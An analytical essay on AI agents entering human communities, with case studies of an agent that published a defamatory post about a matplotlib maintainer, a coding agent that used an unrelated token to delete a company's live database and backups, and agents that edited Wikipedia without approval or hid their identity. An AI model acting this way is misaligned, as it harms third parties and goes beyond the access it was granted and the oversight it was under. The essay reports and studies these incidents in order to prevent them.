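Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement. Shambaugh closed the request under a policy that required a human who could show that they understood the change, according to his first post on the affair, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (copy stored by Longterm Wiki). By his account, the agent then researched him and published a long post that accused him of prejudice and fear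 of competition, and presented invented details as facts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates this to 11 February. Willison (2026), in a note on Shambaugh's post, records that the agent linked to its own post in the project's discussion and added "Judge the code, not the coder".

Judging only the code would have missed the purpose of the task. Shambaugh, in a second post under the title *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, explains that the maintainers had set this problem aside for beginners. He had spent longer finding and describing it than he would have needed to fix it, because he wanted somebody to learn from it. (The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.)

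The agent could have found out that an earlier discussion had reserved the problem for human contributors. Shambaugh pointed to that discussion when he closed the request, and he later told the agent that either the project's public guidelines or the comments on the problem would have explained the decision. By June, Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* barred agents from submitting code or commenting, and warned that maintainers would close AI-generated fixes for beginners' problems. The guidance available in February may have been less clear.

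The guide also advises newcomers to follow other people's discussions and code reviews. This is good advice for a person, but an agent that took it would have seen newcomers submit fixes for beginners' problems with maintainers' help. As on Wikipedia, it would have been watching people do things it wasn't allowed to do. It could have read the comments on that one problem in seconds.

Reading a project's policy might not have been enough, though. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested rarely withdrew even after a checker cited the project's ban on AI contributions. An operator who wanted to be sure would have needed to set the software to hold each submission until a person checked the policy.

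Watching first is arguably more relevant to the attack. An agent that had read a hundred refusals of code would probably have noticed that people normally ask why or move on. But a lack of local knowledge is unlikely to explain why the agent attacked a volunteer by name, since that is unacceptable nearly everywhere and a model's general training covers it. The agent also went through Shambaugh's past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, so a longer look at the community might just have given it more material.

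The agent's instructions are a more likely cause. In the fourth post of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reproduces the file that defined the agent's character. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". Its one "real rule" included not being an asshole, so the attack also broke the operator's own written rule. Shambaugh notes that the agent could edit the file, and nobody knows who wrote some of the lines.

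The operator, who came forward anonymously, had also made it pointless for the agent to ask. When it reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says nobody reviewed the attack before it went out. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running for six days after the attack.

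Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20 per cent that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. An observation period could have helped only in the first case. Even if knowing the local customs would have overridden the agent's instructions one time in three, it would have had only a 25 per cent chance of preventing the attack (0.75 × 1/3). Requiring someone to read each post before publication would have been much more likely to prevent it, though not with an operator who wanted to be left alone.

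### A database gone in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that runs software for car rental companies. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, describes the incident based on an interview with PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, and his public account.

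The agent was doing a routine job in a *staging environment*, a separate copy of a system where developers can try changes. When it found a credential that didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a way to do this and found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to its job. The token gave full access to Railway's controls. The volume had the same name in staging and in the live system, and Railway's interface didn't require confirmation. Customers lost their reservation records.

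Crane had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, so telling the agent to look up the rules wouldn't have been enough. The agent also broke the norm, which holds well beyond PocketOS, that finding a key doesn't entitle anyone to use it. An accounts agent that came across the office manager's banking password in an old email wouldn't be entitled to use it either.

Watching first would have helped very little. If the company's engineers deleted a live volume once a year on average, a month of observation would have had about an 8 per cent chance of including a deletion. The agent may also have believed it was deleting the staging copy, a factual mistake that knowing the company's customs would not have corrected.

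The staging environment was meant to limit what the agent could do, but it failed because the token also worked outside staging. Staged permissions would have failed in the same way, since an agent that can pick up a stronger credential can expand its own permissions without anyone's approval. Asking Crane first would have worked, since he was at his computer. He saw it happen but couldn't stop it in nine seconds. The surest remedies were barriers outside the agent: a token that worked only in staging, an automatic check on destructive actions, and a backup that the same command couldn't affect.

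### What would have stopped each breach

| What the agent did | Was there a written rule against it? | Could the agent have known beforehand? | Likeliest way to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote Wikipedia articles | Yes | Yes, and it seems to have known | Applying for approval, with publishing blocked until then |
| Complained about an editor | Partly | Partly, from the bot policy and old disputes | The operator replies instead; perhaps watching first |
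| Sent code to matplotlib | Yes, though its wording in February is unclear | Yes, from the discussion of the problem | Reading that discussion, or asking a maintainer |
| Attacked Shambaugh | Yes, including one in its own instructions | Yes | A person reads posts before publication |
| Deleted PocketOS's database | Yes, in the project's settings | Yes, but it may have mistaken the target | A restricted token and a confirmation step |

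Observation is a plausible remedy in only one row, and even there it isn't the best one. But these cases can't show how often watching would help in general, because they are the kind that make the news, such as a deleted database. An agent that paid an invoice before Ruth had seen it wouldn't be reported. The agent that kept tagging a vice-president became known only because Qadri and colleagues interviewed the staff. An observation period has the best chance of preventing failures like these, which are probably far more common than attacks on volunteers.

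### Who sets the terms of entry

Two of these agents, the ones on Wikipedia and in matplotlib, entered communities that hadn't invited them. Their operators were strangers who chose when the agents would start, and volunteers had to deal with the results. In the accounts office, the wholesaler is both host and operator, so it can decide how long its agent should watch.

The operators' side has some good arguments. Jacobs told an interviewer that Wikipedia lacked important information and that his agent could probably do a decent job of adding it. He accepted that editors might want to block the agent, but thought they went too far when they tried to manipulate it and find out who he was. ForkLog reports that he also expects dealings with agents to become normal and wants hosts to find more constructive ways to handle them. TomWikiAssist complained that Wikipedia's policies "assume a person",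 and editors also disagreed about how well the rules fitted agents. The Wikipedian describes a debate with more than 140 comments, in which some editors thought the rule against bot-like editing already covered agents and others pointed out that an agent can edit at a human pace. A slow procedure with unclear scope also deprives readers of useful contributions.

Hosts are concerned first about the work agents create for volunteers, who have to check what an agent writes. An agent can write all day and night, as Lebleu told Adair, and so cause disruption on a much larger scale than a human editor can. Hosts may also have aims that a good article or a faster function doesn't serve. Matplotlib's maintainers wanted to train beginners, and one influential Wikipedia editor told Adair that the community cares that humans write the content. An agent shouldn't treat either aim as a mistake to correct.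 NumPy's *AI Policy* forbids agents to submit code autonomously, and Wikipedia's editors adopted their stricter guideline by 40 votes to 2, according to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*.

The hosts have the better case on whether an agent may enter, because they know what their community is for and bear most of the harm if the agent turns out badly. An operator who thinks the terms are foolish can argue for changing them, under their own name, before the agent starts. If a host hasn't said anything about agents, the operator should ask. Learning the customs perfectly doesn't give an agent a right to enter. If a project doesn't accept agents, the agent shouldn't submit code there, so there is no reason for an observation period before submitting.

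Hosts can also expect the operator to do some of the learning. Wikipedia's *Not ready to be a bot operator* tells unsuccessful applicants to gain more experience with Wikipedia and try bots that need no approval. Jacobs could have spent a few evenings editing and learned how the community treats bots before his agent interacted with its members.

An agent that only reads a site can still slow it down for everyone else, so large-scale automated watching needs the host's consent. Wikipedia's bot policy tells operators to avoid unnecessary requests and bars bots from downloading large parts of the site page by page when bulk copies are available. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that it had found activity by agents it believed OpenAI had operated. *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says this activity included unapproved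 edits, mostly tests on pages that general readers don't see, and heavy traffic that "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* (Holt, 2026) quotes the foundation as "deeply concerned" about such agents.

The drawback of strict terms is that they are easiest to enforce against agents that identify themselves. Lebleu called it fortunate that TomWikiAssist had operated openly, since other agents have a reason to hide if disclosure gets them banned. Later in March, editors reported a second suspected agent, which had disguised its internet connection and ignored warnings. A host that offers no legitimate way in discourages honest operators from coming forward without reducing dishonest operators' access. It should at least say where operators can ask for access and what their agents may do while they wait for an answer.

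In AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Jimmy Wales rules out direct editing because he doesn't trust AI enough, but he thinks agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. An agent in that role would do a small job the community needs and learn from editors' replies which kinds of news they want.
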